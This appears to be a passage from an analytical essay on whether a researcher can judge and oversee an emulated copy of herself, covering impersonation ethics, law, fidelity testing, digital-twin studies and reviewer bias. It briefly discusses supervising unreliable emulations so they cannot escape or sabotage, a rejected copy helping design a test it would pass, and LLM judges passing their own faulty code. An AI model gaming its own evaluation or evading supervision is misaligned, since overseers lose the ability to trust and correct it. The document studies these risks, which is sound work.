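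Wyeth's plan leaves more authority with the living person. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he writes, "You are the source and definition of your own values," and claims that a person's values cannot exist in that person's absence. Until a full emulation exists, he would have a program treat itself as an unfinished copy. It would act on its best guess about the person's interests and keep studying her to improve that guess.

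The researcher's copy could take a similar attitude when it claims to speak for her. It could present its view of the monitoring argument as a prediction that she would reject the argument too if she spent ten months on the problem. She could then test the prediction, at least partly, by working through its main steps. But a copy that wants to speak for itself shouldn't have to pretend that its opinions are only forecasts of hers.

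### What if the copy says "I"?

The copy may be so sure the original will eventually withdraw the argument that it writes to the committee in her name and withdraws it. This wrongs her even if the prediction is correct.

The philosopher James Kirkpatrick argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) that people have an interest in being the only source of the actions and performances that others attribute to them. He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature and pays himself the £50. B gets only what he is owed, but he still wrongs A, because it was up to A to authorise the payment. Likewise, it was up to the original to withdraw her argument.

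Kirkpatrick has to explain why painters and cartoonists do not commit the same wrong. He thinks a painter depicts someone through the painter's own skill and judgement. Deepfake software simulates someone, using the person's face or voice as raw material for a new performance. In his view, labelling a deepfake "fake" prevents deception but does not remove the wrong, just as a forger still wrongs the account holder if the bank spots the forgery.

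The original's consent removes the objection to using a copy, but only for the uses they agreed to. An actor who agreed to perform in a film has not agreed to let someone generate an identical scene with software. Similarly, a researcher who agrees to have a copy work on alignment has not agreed to have it give evidence to parliament.

Some of this depends on an intuition that not everyone shares. Kirkpatrick's central case is a pornographic deepfake that its maker keeps private and nobody else could ever discover. He thinks making it is wrong, but admits that some readers will disagree and offers his account mainly to those who don't. The letter to the committee is an easier case, because people will act on it and the original will have to answer for it.

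The account fits less well when the copy speaks for itself. A deepfake has no will and makes its victim appear to say things they never chose to say, but a copy that says "I no longer accept that argument" has chosen those words and means them. The words mislead only listeners who think "I" refers to the original.

The copy also has the interest that Kirkpatrick describes, in being the only source of what appears under its name. When the original defends the monitoring argument before the committee, newspapers will report that the researcher stands by it, under a name the copy has used for as long as it remembers. The copy could complain that the original has spoken for it without permission. This interest in sole authorship is another self-regarding desire that both inherited, and they cannot both satisfy it while they share the name.

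Separate names would largely solve this, though the copy would lose a reputation that it remembers earning. The shared voice is a harder problem. Kirkpatrick holds that people should control the use of their faces and voices to generate new performances. On a strict reading, the copy would need the original's permission to speak aloud in the only voice it has ever had. That seems too strong, because it would treat the copy as a recording of her rather than as a speaker. A more reasonable rule would let the copy use the voice with anyone who knows the copy is talking, and require it to identify itself in public.

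Kirkpatrick's objection applies fully to the laboratory. If managers edited the copy until it endorsed the company's safety plan, they would be using the researcher's identity to express a view that neither she nor the unedited copy had chosen. The same would be true if they trained an imitation to praise the plan in her style, although Kirkpatrick's account would then have to extend beyond faces and voices to style.

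### Replicas and the law

People already make simple replicas of one another. Besides the models of Supreme Court justices, Olteanu and colleagues mention models of particular chess players and a study that simulated the attitudes and behaviour of 1,052 real people. A judge's opinions are public, so a developer could train a model on them without asking the judge. An academic's papers are nearly as easy to obtain. Anyone who disliked the original's testimony could build a crude imitation of her, ask it about the monitoring argument and publish the answer. The imitation would reproduce less of her knowledge than the copy does and would have no stake in the matter, but a busy reader might not notice the difference.

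Olteanu and colleagues distinguish between a replica that substitutes for someone who wants to delegate a task and one that displaces someone by taking over their role to their detriment. The researcher's copy could go from substituting for her to displacing her without changing what it does. It is her substitute if she asks it to attend a meeting for her, but it has displaced her if the organisers then stop inviting her because they find its answers quicker and more up to date. She would still have her legal power, but fewer people would ask her to use it.

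In the United States, the original's main legal protection is the right of publicity, which Kirkpatrick describes as giving people varying degrees of control over the commercial use of their names and likenesses. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1977, after a human cannonball sued a broadcaster for televising his act. These laws could help the original if a company used the copy's voice to advertise a product. They would probably not help her if the copy contradicted her at a seminar or in a policy paper, because courts usually apply them to advertising and promotion. Kirkpatrick considers this a gap because people also have an interest in controlling non-commercial uses.

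Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask to see, correct and delete the personal data that an organisation holds about them. In March 2025, Methuku and Myakala found that the regulation had no specific provisions for AI clones of a person. It was unclear how someone could withdraw consent once a clone was in wide use, or whether a company that deleted the clone could keep other versions derived from it.

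The basic rights in data protection law would be as troubling for an emulation as the gaps. If a court decided that a model of the researcher's mind was her personal data, she might be able to demand that the laboratory correct the copy's opinion of the monitoring argument or delete the copy, while the copy could make no such demand about her.

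## Can the original tell whether the copy is faithful?

The copy may have turned against the monitoring argument because the laboratory had copied the researcher badly. To check, the laboratory could ask the original. It could also ask both of them the same questions and count how often they agree, which her feelings about the copy would influence less.

### A test with a ceiling

Suppose that on day 0, just after the copying, the original and the copy answer a thousand questions in separate rooms. (If she had answered them before the copying, the copy would remember what she said.) The questions cover research judgement, ethics, personal history and how she would act in various situations. The copy gives her answer 76% of the time. That sounds poor, but two weeks later the laboratory puts the same questions to her again, and she gives her own earlier answer only 80% of the time. People change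 their minds, misread questions and choose almost at random when they don't care. To allow for this, the laboratory divides the copy's agreement with her by her agreement with herself. The result is the copy's normalised fidelity:

0.76 ÷ 0.80 = 0.95

Her 80% agreement with herself is the ceiling, because a faithful copy shouldn't be expected to match her more closely than that. The test only compares the two of them and doesn't reward high ability. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if the original has dyslexia, her emulation should have it too.

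A copy can match the original's answers more often than she repeats them herself, but that doesn't make it better than a faithful copy. Suppose she repeats her answers 80% of the time, every question has two options, and she picks her favourite with probability q each time. She repeats herself if she picks the favourite twice or the other option twice, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, which makes q about 0.89. A perfect copy would waver as often as she does and match her 80% of the time. A copy that always gave her favourite answer would match her 89% of the time and score 0.89 / 0.8 = 1.11. This second copy would be more consistent than she is, which could matter if her colleagues rely on her to have second thoughts.

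In *Identity from the Outside*, a preprint on AI systems that imitate particular people, Brunet (2026) proposes that over long periods an imitation should match the range of responses the person might give and how likely each one is, rather than the particular responses she gave. To check this, the laboratory would have to ask each question several times in different words and compare how much the original's and the copy's answers vary.

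The test also needs to be long. With a hundred questions, chance alone could move the copy's 76% by about eight points in either direction, so a score of 0.95 would not show that the copy was imperfect. With a thousand questions, the margin is under three points, but the original would need days to answer that many twice.

She could also change the result on purpose. If she answers carelessly the second time and repeats herself only 72% of the time, the ceiling drops and the copy's score rises to 1.06. If she wants the copy to fail, she can give answers that are not typical of her in the first round, note them down and repeat them in the second. Linssen and Koene say that testers can design questions to catch inconsistency and exaggeration, but these methods were made for people with less to gain and less skill at research.

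### What imitations of real people have scored

Nobody can give this test to an emulation, but several groups have given versions of it to language models that imitate individuals. In most of these systems, a general model reads a person's survey answers or interview and then answers new questions as that person. This is cruder than the trained imitation a laboratory would want.

The best-known study covers 1,052 Americans who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, AI imitations of the participants in the 2024 version matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. The current revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues,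 2024), repeats the test with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds simple benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| How the answers were produced | Match with the person | Divided by the person's own consistency | Share of the gap between "most common answer" and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
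| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' data and answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Giving the most common answer to every question earns a normalised score of 0.75 without taking any account of who the person is. A score of 0.95, like that of the researcher's copy, may therefore mean less than it seems to. The smaller model reached 0.95 after learning from other people's answers to the same questions, and it still missed a fifth of what distinguishes an individual's answers from the most common ones.

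Questions on which the researcher and her colleagues agree provide little evidence about whether the laboratory copied her in particular, so it should compare the copy with her colleagues as well as with her. For example, she might repeat her own answers 80% of the time, while the copy matches them 76% of the time and the most common answers among alignment researchers match them 60% of the time. The copy would then have covered 16 of the 20 percentage points between 60% and 80%, or four-fifths of the gap.

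Some tests have found much less individuality. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", imitations of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. An earlier study had reported that the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and gave the twins the same tasks. They measured accuracy by distance, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts about each person averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629. The difference between the twins and the demographic models could easily be chance.

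The 500 answers helped the twins rank people. For each question, Peng and colleagues measured how well the twins' answers tracked differences between participants. The average correlation was 0.20 with all the answers and 0.145 with demographic facts alone, where 1 would be perfect. Park and colleagues may have got better results partly because they predicted attitudes from an interview about the person's life and views, while Peng and colleagues often asked about subjects that the original answers did not cover. A laboratory would want its copy to do new research, so Peng's result is probably the more relevant one.

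Accurate averages can hide how poorly digital twins represent individuals. If someone shuffled the twins' answers so that each person received a stranger's, the average would stay the same, but the twins would no longer represent anyone. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this point to explain how twins can reproduce an experiment's average effect while giving little information about who differs from it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that, on personality questionnaires, many models stayed close to what is typical of people in general or of the model itself. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only on some traits. Predicting the average works tolerably for most people but badly for unusual people, whom a laboratory would probably choose to copy.

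The results on behaviour are worse for the laboratory than those on opinions. Park's participants also played economic games for real money, in which they could share, trust a partner or contribute to a common fund. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of these choices, and the models kept choosing more like the profit-maximising player of economic theory than people do. A researcher's trustworthiness depends on what she does when honesty is against her interests, and her answers to questions about honesty may predict that poorly.

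### Could experts recognise the person?

A researcher's value lies mostly in what she writes and argues, which no multiple-choice test captures. An experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to testing this. With his permission, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and for each question kept the model's first four answers that met mechanical rules about length and wording. According to *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), 25 experts on his work picked his real answer out of the five 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the team had expected 80%.

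The experts did see some difference. In Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022), an early report of the experiment, they rated how much each answer resembled Dennett, giving his own answers 3.5 out of 5 and the model's 2.3. Schwitzgebel also warned that this was not a Turing test, because the experts saw single short answers and could not ask follow-up questions. He had no doubt that a longer conversation would soon have exposed the model.

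The experts did worst on a question about whether a robot could have beliefs. Eleven of the 25 chose an answer in which the model said that some existing robots do. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, which denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, attributes this to Dennett's earlier views rather than to carelessness by the experts. For most of his career, Dennett famously held that a chess computer has beliefs if we can best predict its moves by assuming so. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but his later writings were a small part of the model's training data, so the model's answer matched his views from the 1980s better than his own answer did.

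Dennett later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still regarded chess computers as agents of a very limited sort. Anyone who graded the model against that answer would have marked it wrong by a standard that Dennett himself wanted to amend. A laboratory should therefore let the original revise her answers, but it should collect the revisions before she sees the copy's answers.

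### What only she knows, and what she gets wrong

Dennett's experts could draw on his published work. The original also has unpublished memories, which the laboratory can turn into a scored test. After the copying, she lists 200 private events, such as a remark her supervisor made on a train, and mixes in 50 plausible events that never happened. The copy says which ones it remembers, and she takes the same test some months later, when she has forgotten how she made the list. A faithful emulation should remember about as many of the real events as she does and accept about as few of the false ones. A trained imitation that guesses well might accept many real events, but it would probably accept many false ones too.

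Nobody but the original could write this test or check it. If she lists an invented event as real, the copy will lose a mark for correctly rejecting it, and only the copy will know. The laboratory can limit the damage by favouring events that one other person witnessed. Brunet suggests that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse test an imitation in different ways, because those close to someone know how she has changed over the years as well as what she is like now. But if her husband remembers an event, she is no longer the only person who could have supplied it.

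Her knowledge of her own motives is less reliable than her memory of events. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of the fifteen rounds used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter even when the team counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

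Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether it extends beyond snap judgements about strangers to moral opinions. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with various statements, then used a hidden patch of glue to replace two of them with their opposites. When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals. Many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected.

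A researcher probably knows her views on AI alignment better than the average person knows the views they express on a questionnaire. Still, if she reads the copy's reasoning and says "yes, that's how I think", she may be doing what participants in these experiments did when they defended the wrong photograph, so her agreement is weaker evidence that the copy is faithful. She may also be wrong when she disowns an answer. Suppose the copy drops a difficult project after three weeks out of boredom, and she objects that she never gives up for that reason. Her colleagues may know that she often does. In that case, the laboratory would have copied her accurately, and she would be mistaking her own fault for a copying error.

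A blind test guards against some of this. The laboratory shows her pairs of answers to the same question, one from her and one from the copy, and asks which is hers. Brunet measures a judge's ability to tell them apart as

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

If she is right half the time, her advantage is 0 and the two are indistinguishable to her. If she is right 75% of the time, it is 0.5. The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the sign, so a judge who is right only 10% of the time scores 0.8, because nobody could be wrong so often without seeing the difference. An original who kept choosing the copy's answers to make it look good would therefore reveal that she can tell them apart from her own. But she could hide this by tossing a coin, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that she can't tell them apart. Even a high score may mean only that she remembers what she wrote, so the laboratory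 should wait until she has forgotten, or give the same pairs to other people who know her.

### Poor copying or later change?

In the running example, the laboratory asks for the original's opinion at the end of the month. Suppose it first tests the copy then and finds a normalised fidelity of 0.80. The copy may have been poor, with a fidelity of 0.80 from the start, or it may have been excellent at first and moved away from the original during ten months of separate life. The score and the original's impression that "this isn't me" would be the same in both cases.

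The laboratory needs to know whether the copying was poor or the copy diverged later. If the copying was poor, the laboratory should improve its methods, and it has no reason to trust anything the copy inherited, including its honesty. If the copy was accurate at first and then diverged, a new copy made by the same method would probably diverge too.

A test on day 0 distinguishes copying errors from later changes. If the copy scored 0.95 then and 0.80 now, most of the change came later. Comparing each one's current answers with its day-0 answers also shows which has changed more. If the original still gives 79% of her day-0 answers at the end of the month and the copy gives only 66% of its own, the copy has changed more, as one would expect given the time it has lived through. Without the day-0 test, the laboratory might still be able to restart and question a stored version of the copy,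 but it could never recover the original's day-0 answers because it has no stored version of her.

Linssen and Koene also recommend testing immediately after the upload, because they expect that leaving a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and goals. An early test would reduce the risk of mistaking those changes for faults in the emulation, but wouldn't eliminate it. Even if the copying was perfect, a person who has just learned that she is software may give different answers about her health, her children and the future within minutes.

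Questions about oneself need especially careful wording. If asked "Do you want to be first author?", the original and a perfect copy would both say yes, which would count as a match. If asked "Should the woman with the human body be first author?", they might disagree, because each wants to be first author herself. Whoever writes the questions could raise or lower the copy's score by choosing one form or the other, which is a reason not to let the original write them.

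Even a perfect score on day 0 would not show that the copy learns as she does. Brunet separates a person's present traits and memories from the way experience changes them, and thinks the second is much harder to copy. A copy might hold all her opinions but abandon them too easily when someone argues with it. The laboratory would see nothing wrong at first, and would later blame the copy's experiences for a fault in the copying. It could test for this on day 0 by giving her and the copy the same unfamiliar paper and comparing how far each changes their mind. In Brunet's view, the best possible imitation would change as the original would have changed in its place. Nobody can observe how she would have changed, because she will not have the copy's ten months of experiences.

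Brunet also conjectures that a copy that knows it can be saved or restored may gradually behave less like a person with only one life. It might take risks that the original would avoid because she can't return to an earlier state. He presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, and it depends on assumptions, including that the copy has something at stake.

The day-0 baseline is least clear for a trained imitation. The model of Dennett was trained on decades of his work, and Schwitzgebel describes such replicas as a snapshot or an average of a person's output over time. An imitation trained on the researcher's whole career might disagree with her on day 0 because it reflects opinions she gave up ten years earlier. Giving recent writing more weight would help, but Schwitzgebel warns that relying too heavily on a small body of text can produce strange or unstable results. It is easier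 to imitate a productive writer like Dennett as he was at a particular time than someone who publishes a paper a year.

### What does "faithful" have to mean?

So far the test has weighted all mismatches equally. Suppose 20 of the thousand questions concern honesty under pressure, and the copy gets all of them wrong but is otherwise perfect. A perfect copy would match the original on 800 questions, including 16 of those 20, so this copy matches her on 784 and has a normalised fidelity of 0.98. It scores higher than the copy in the earlier example, even though the laboratory should never run it.

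Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, discusses a similar problem with the simulation itself in *Faithful simulation* (2016). He imagines asking a powerful AI system to scan a person and run a simulation that thinks faster than she does. The simulation can't be exact, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic and tiny differences grow until the two behave differently. The designer therefore has to decide which differences to allow.

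Yudkowsky calls a simulation adequate if using it is worth almost as much as using the real person. This standard rules out a copy that fails only on honesty, but it requires someone to specify everything that makes the person valuable. He hoped that a simpler standard, "faithful", would mostly suffice. A faithful simulation would preserve how the brain works closely enough to exclude the disastrous errors, perhaps along with many harmless ones, so the AI system would not have to tell them apart.

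Yudkowsky wanted the system to check faithfulness on small pieces of brain, up to about two interacting cortical columns, which are small blocks of connected neurons. Comparing whole brains might require running millions of simulated people for ten seconds each and then switching them off, which could amount to killing them. However, small errors can add up. Random errors in how much serotonin each simulated synapse releases may largely cancel out, but if every synapse releases slightly too much, the errors could together turn the person into a psychopath, even if each is too small to matter by itself. The same worry applies to questionnaires, because a copy could be slightly more willing to cut corners in every answer without giving a clearly wrong answer to any.

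In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano proposed judging the simulation by its behaviour instead. One system would build the simulation, and an equally capable one would try to tell it from the real person. The simulation would pass if the second system failed. The second system would have to learn which differences to look for, which Christiano suspected would be easy for a powerful system if the difference was important. He also suspected that Yudkowsky would think this far too hard to rely on.

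On day 0, the original is a natural candidate for the second role because she is about as capable as her copy. But she can only compare behaviour, so she could not notice the extra serotonin until it affected what the copy said or did.

### What a stake does to the verdict

The laboratory will probably not rely on scores alone, but will also ask the original to review the results, talk to the copy and say whether to accept it as faithful. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how her interests change what her answer means.

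Suppose the laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that the copy is faithful before the validator reports. A neutral validator would accept 90% of faithful copies and 20% of unfaithful ones. Out of 100 copies, she would accept 72 faithful ones and 4 unfaithful ones, so an accepted copy would have about a 95% chance of being faithful. She would reject 8 faithful copies and 16 unfaithful ones, so a rejected copy would have about a 33% chance of being faithful.

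A validator who sees the copy as a rival is stricter, accepting only half of the faithful copies and 5% of the unfaithful ones. A validator who wants the copy approved, perhaps because its papers will appear under her name, accepts 98% of the faithful copies and 60% of the unfaithful ones.

| Validator | Accepts if faithful | Accepts if unfaithful | Chance the copy is faithful if she accepts | Chance the copy is faithful if she rejects |
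|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Rival | 50% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Wants approval | 98% | 60% | 0.87 | 0.17 |

A verdict is most informative when it goes against the validator's interest. The rival's acceptance of the copy should raise the laboratory's confidence more than a neutral validator's would, and rejection by the validator who wanted approval should lower it more than a neutral rejection would. Verdicts that match the validator's interest change the estimate much less. The rival's rejection lowers the chance that the copy is faithful only from 0.80 to 0.68, and acceptance by the validator who wanted approval raises it only to 0.87.

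The informative verdicts are also less common. The rival would accept 41 copies in 100, and the validator who wants approval would reject about 10. The rival would accept only one unfaithful copy, compared with four for the neutral validator, but she would also reject 40 faithful ones. A laboratory that thinks an unfaithful copy would be catastrophic might still prefer her.

All this assumes that the laboratory knows what the original wants. She has reasons to want either result, since rejecting the copy would protect her published argument but cast doubt on results she hopes to share. Suppose the laboratory thinks she is equally likely to be a rival or to want the copy approved. Averaging the acceptance rates for these two cases gives 74% for faithful copies and 32.5% for unfaithful ones. The chance that the copy is faithful is then 0.90 if she accepts it and 0.61 if she rejects it. A laboratory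 that assumed she was neutral would put the chance after a rejection at 0.33, and might shut down a copy that was probably faithful.

If she knows that the laboratory gives extra weight to praise from a rival, she could also exploit the rule by complaining about the copy for a few weeks before approving it. The laboratory should judge her interest from facts such as her contract and the author lists, which are harder to fake than an attitude. It also helps to ask her on day 0, before the copy has produced anything worth fighting over, because she may not yet know whether she will want it to pass.

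### What to do with a copy that fails

If the original rejects a copy, the laboratory still has an emulation that may be very capable. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered whether such emulations could be put to work. He thought the first productive emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs more than faithful copies of carefully chosen people. Developers might have gradually altered them, often in novel ways, to improve their performance. A company or state that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous advantage to its competitors, and a longer wait would make it more likely that somebody used the unreliable ones widely.

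Shulman proposed having the unreliable emulations help shorten the wait, with people supervising them so that they can't escape or sabotage the project. Supervision would slow the work. Suppose an emulation does a hundred hours' work in one hour. If a person then needs one hour to check it, the two together work at fifty times human speed. If the check takes ten hours, the rate falls to about nine times. Shulman argued that the gain could still be large.

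If Shulman is right, the laboratory could use the copy even if the original rejects it. Her verdict would determine how much supervision the copy needs, so managers would have less reason to press her to approve it. But a rejected copy might be assigned to improve the scanning method or write better tests of fidelity, knowing that its own future could depend on the results. It could help design a test that it would pass, and the original would be the person best placed to notice.

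## Can the original oversee the copy's research?

A copy that passes every test of fidelity will still make mistakes, because the researcher also made mistakes before day 0. The laboratory therefore wants somebody to review the copy's work for as long as the copy runs. Suppose the copy's main result is a method for detecting deception in AI models, written up in 200 pages, and the original has to find its errors before the laboratory relies on it.

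The original has obvious qualifications for overseeing the copy. She knows the field and remembers the failed attempts that led to the project. She also knows how the copy tends to go wrong, because she tends to make the same mistakes. If she has a habit of calling a step "routine" when she hasn't checked it, she will stop to check when she sees that word in the copy's proofs, while a stranger might read on.

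People seem to know things about their own work that reviewers miss. In 2023 a team asked authors who had submitted several papers to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, to rank them from best to worst. The team then adjusted the reviewers' scores to agree with each author's ranking. According to *Rejoinder* (2026), the team's reply to comments on the experiment, this reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers. For the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, it fell from 2.16 to 1.00. But *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) points out that the authors understood their rankings would not influence any decision. The original, by contrast, would be judging work that is only partly hers, and a great deal would depend on her judgment.

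### Shared blind spots

Even an original with no stake in the research would have a serious weakness as a reviewer. She would probably find fewer of the flaws the copy missed than an outsider would, because a mind very like hers has already looked for them and failed to see them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the copy checked its work as carefully as it could and still missed 100 flaws, an outsider might find 60 of them and the original only 30.

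Suppose 40 of the flaws are slips, such as a wrong index, which the copy would have caught on a better day. The other 60 follow from false beliefs that the researcher already held on day 0, such as one about what a certain training method can do to a model. The original knows the copy's habits, so she finds 30 of the 40 slips, but she finds none of the other flaws because she holds the same beliefs. The outsider finds 60% of each kind, which is 24 slips and 36 of the other flaws.

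If they search independently, the original finds 30% of the 40 flaws that the outsider missed. Together they catch

60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72

The 28 that remain are 4 slips and 24 flaws that come from the shared beliefs. Even if she found every slip the outsider missed, the two of them would find only 76. A second, equally good outsider working independently would bring the total to 84.

The laboratory might not notice her weakness. If it tested reviewers by planting slips in a paper, she would find 75% of them and the outsider 60%, so she would look like the better choice.

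The laboratory could also misjudge how many flaws are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The laboratory could do the same with two reviewers. The outsider found 60 flaws and the original found 30, with 18 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 60 × 30 ÷ 18 = 100. That is correct, but only because the outsider was equally good at finding flaws that follow from the original's false beliefs and flaws that don't. If he came from the same school of research as the original and shared most of those beliefs, he might find only 12 of the 60 flaws that follow from them. He would then report 36 flaws, 18 of them also on her list, and the estimate would fall to 60. The two reviewers would have found 48 between them, so the laboratory would think 12 were left when there were really 52.

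Ordinary peer review may have the same problem. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* relies partly on the conjecture that reviewers favor papers that share their working assumptions. A reviewer from a rival school would be less likely to share the original's blind spots, but he might also reject sound work because he dislikes its assumptions.

Divergence might help the original notice false beliefs that the copy has picked up since day 0, because she doesn't share them. But as the copy changes, her knowledge of its habits goes out of date.

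### What a stake does to her review

Rivalry gives the original a motive to block the copy's result, delay it or make it look minor. Their shared reputation gives her a motive to approve weak work and keep quiet about errors. The table changes the illustration for each case, but the outsider still finds 60.

| The original | Real flaws she reports | Sound passages she criticises | Real flaws caught with the outsider | What the laboratory sees |
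|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 30 | 5 | 72 | A fairly critical report |
| Is a rival | 36 | 50 | 74 | A very long, careful report and a late result |
| Protects the shared name | 10 | 0 | 64 | A short, favourable report and a quick result |

The rival looks harder and finds 36 of the 40 slips. Being a rival doesn't reduce her blind spots, so the total rises only from 72 to 74, and she also objects to 50 sound passages. The copy can answer those objections quickly, but if she takes half a working day to consider each answer, she will delay the result by five weeks, during which the copy would live through almost a year. She would look conscientious to the laboratory, especially if it checked a few of her objections and found them right.

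The lenient original finds 30 flaws and reports 10. The outsider catches 12 of the 20 that the original leaves out, and the laboratory never hears about the other 8. The original would probably not choose the 20 at random, because the errors that also appear in her own papers embarrass her most. Her report looks the same as an honest report on a better piece of work. If it persuades the laboratory to save money by dropping the outsider, 90 flaws will get through.

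Comparing the original's report with the outsider's would help show whether she is being lenient. An honest original would report about 18 of the 24 slips on the outsider's list, while a lenient one would report 6. If she misses slips of a kind she normally catches, the laboratory should suspect that she is holding back. If she misses only flaws that follow from her own long-held views, she probably can't see them.

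She might also avoid giving a clear verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) lists this among the ways incentives distort reviews, and notes that a conflict of interest can encourage it when reviewers fear retaliation. The original has an unusual reason to fear it, because the copy remembers everything she did before day 0, including the figure she touched up.

### Experiments on reviewers with a stake

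Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested how competition affects reviewers. As Balietti explains in The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant anonymously scored three of the others' pictures from 0 to 10. High-scoring pictures went on display and earned their makers money. Each displayed picture earned a fixed sum in one version of the game, while in the competitive version the successful artists shared the reward.

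Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative over time, but it also made the reviews less fair. Some reviewers deliberately marked down people who had chosen the same exhibition as they had, and reviewers agreed less with one another. The team measured quality independently by collecting 23,627 ratings from 620 people online. Reviewers rejected more good pictures under competition and accepted more poor ones without it, so the higher rejection rate did not raise the average quality of the pictures displayed. This fits the illustration, in which the rival's severity delays sound work and removes few extra flaws.

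The same pattern appears on a much larger scale outside the laboratory. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed 38 million ratings made over ten years on Threadless, a website where people compete to design T-shirts and score one another's entries from 0 to 5 stars. Members entered the contest in some weeks and only voted in others, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings with and without a stake in the contest.

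On average, competitors were slightly less likely than non-competitors to give a design no stars. The sabotage came from the best designers, who became up to 6 percentage points more likely to give one another no stars when they were competing. They were more generous to competitors with little chance of beating them. When the website doubled the weekly prize from $500 to $1,000, competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give no stars, although outside voters thought the designs had improved. Riedl and colleagues estimate that without this sabotage, a different design would have won 12% of all contests and 25% of close ones.

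An original's copy is her closest possible competitor, so she may be harsher towards it than towards anyone else. A good record of reviewing other people's papers would then be little evidence that she would judge the copy fairly. She might even review those papers particularly generously, since Riedl and colleagues suggest that people use leniency towards some competitors to justify harshness towards others.

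It would be hard to prove that the original was biased. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) note in *Catch Me if I Can* that Balietti's team detected manipulation by comparing reviewers' scores with a truthful reference. That comparison fails if reviewers lower some scores and raise others, because the spread of scores then looks normal. Stelmakh and colleagues instead designed a test of whether reviewers' rankings help the reviewers' own work more than chance would. The test looks for this effect across a group of reviewers, but the laboratory has only one original.

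The laboratory could look for bias by comparing how often the original rejects results that would make the copy famous with how often she rejects results for which she would share the credit. But if she rejected 10 out of 20 of the first kind and 5 out of 20 of the second, the difference could be due to chance, or the second group of results could be better.

The participants in the game and on the website were mostly strangers competing for modest sums, and they scored pictures by taste instead of looking for errors. They did not share memories, a reputation or beliefs about the work, so the studies provide some evidence about rivalry but almost none about whether people would be lenient towards their own copies.

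### Language models that judge their own work

Experiments on language models have the opposite limitation, because a model that judges its own output has all the blind spots it had when producing it, but no career to protect. AI developers study this because they often use one model to grade another, and a grader that favours its own answers can make a model look better than it is.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether pieces of computer code would pass particular tests. The team could run the tests, so it knew the right answers. For each model, it looked only at tests that the code failed, and calculated

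ratio = (how often the model wrongly passes its own code) ÷ (how often it wrongly passes code by unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a few other models were close to 1 or below it. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with about 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes when judging its own code. Similarly, the original could be an excellent reviewer in general and still miss important flaws in the copy's research.

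The ratio cannot show why a model passes its own faulty code. The model might recognise and favour its own style, or it might have misread the problem when writing the code and again when checking it. Some models judged their own output more harshly in the test on medical conversations, where the criteria are less objective and the reference was a majority vote among five models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had a ratio of 0.71.

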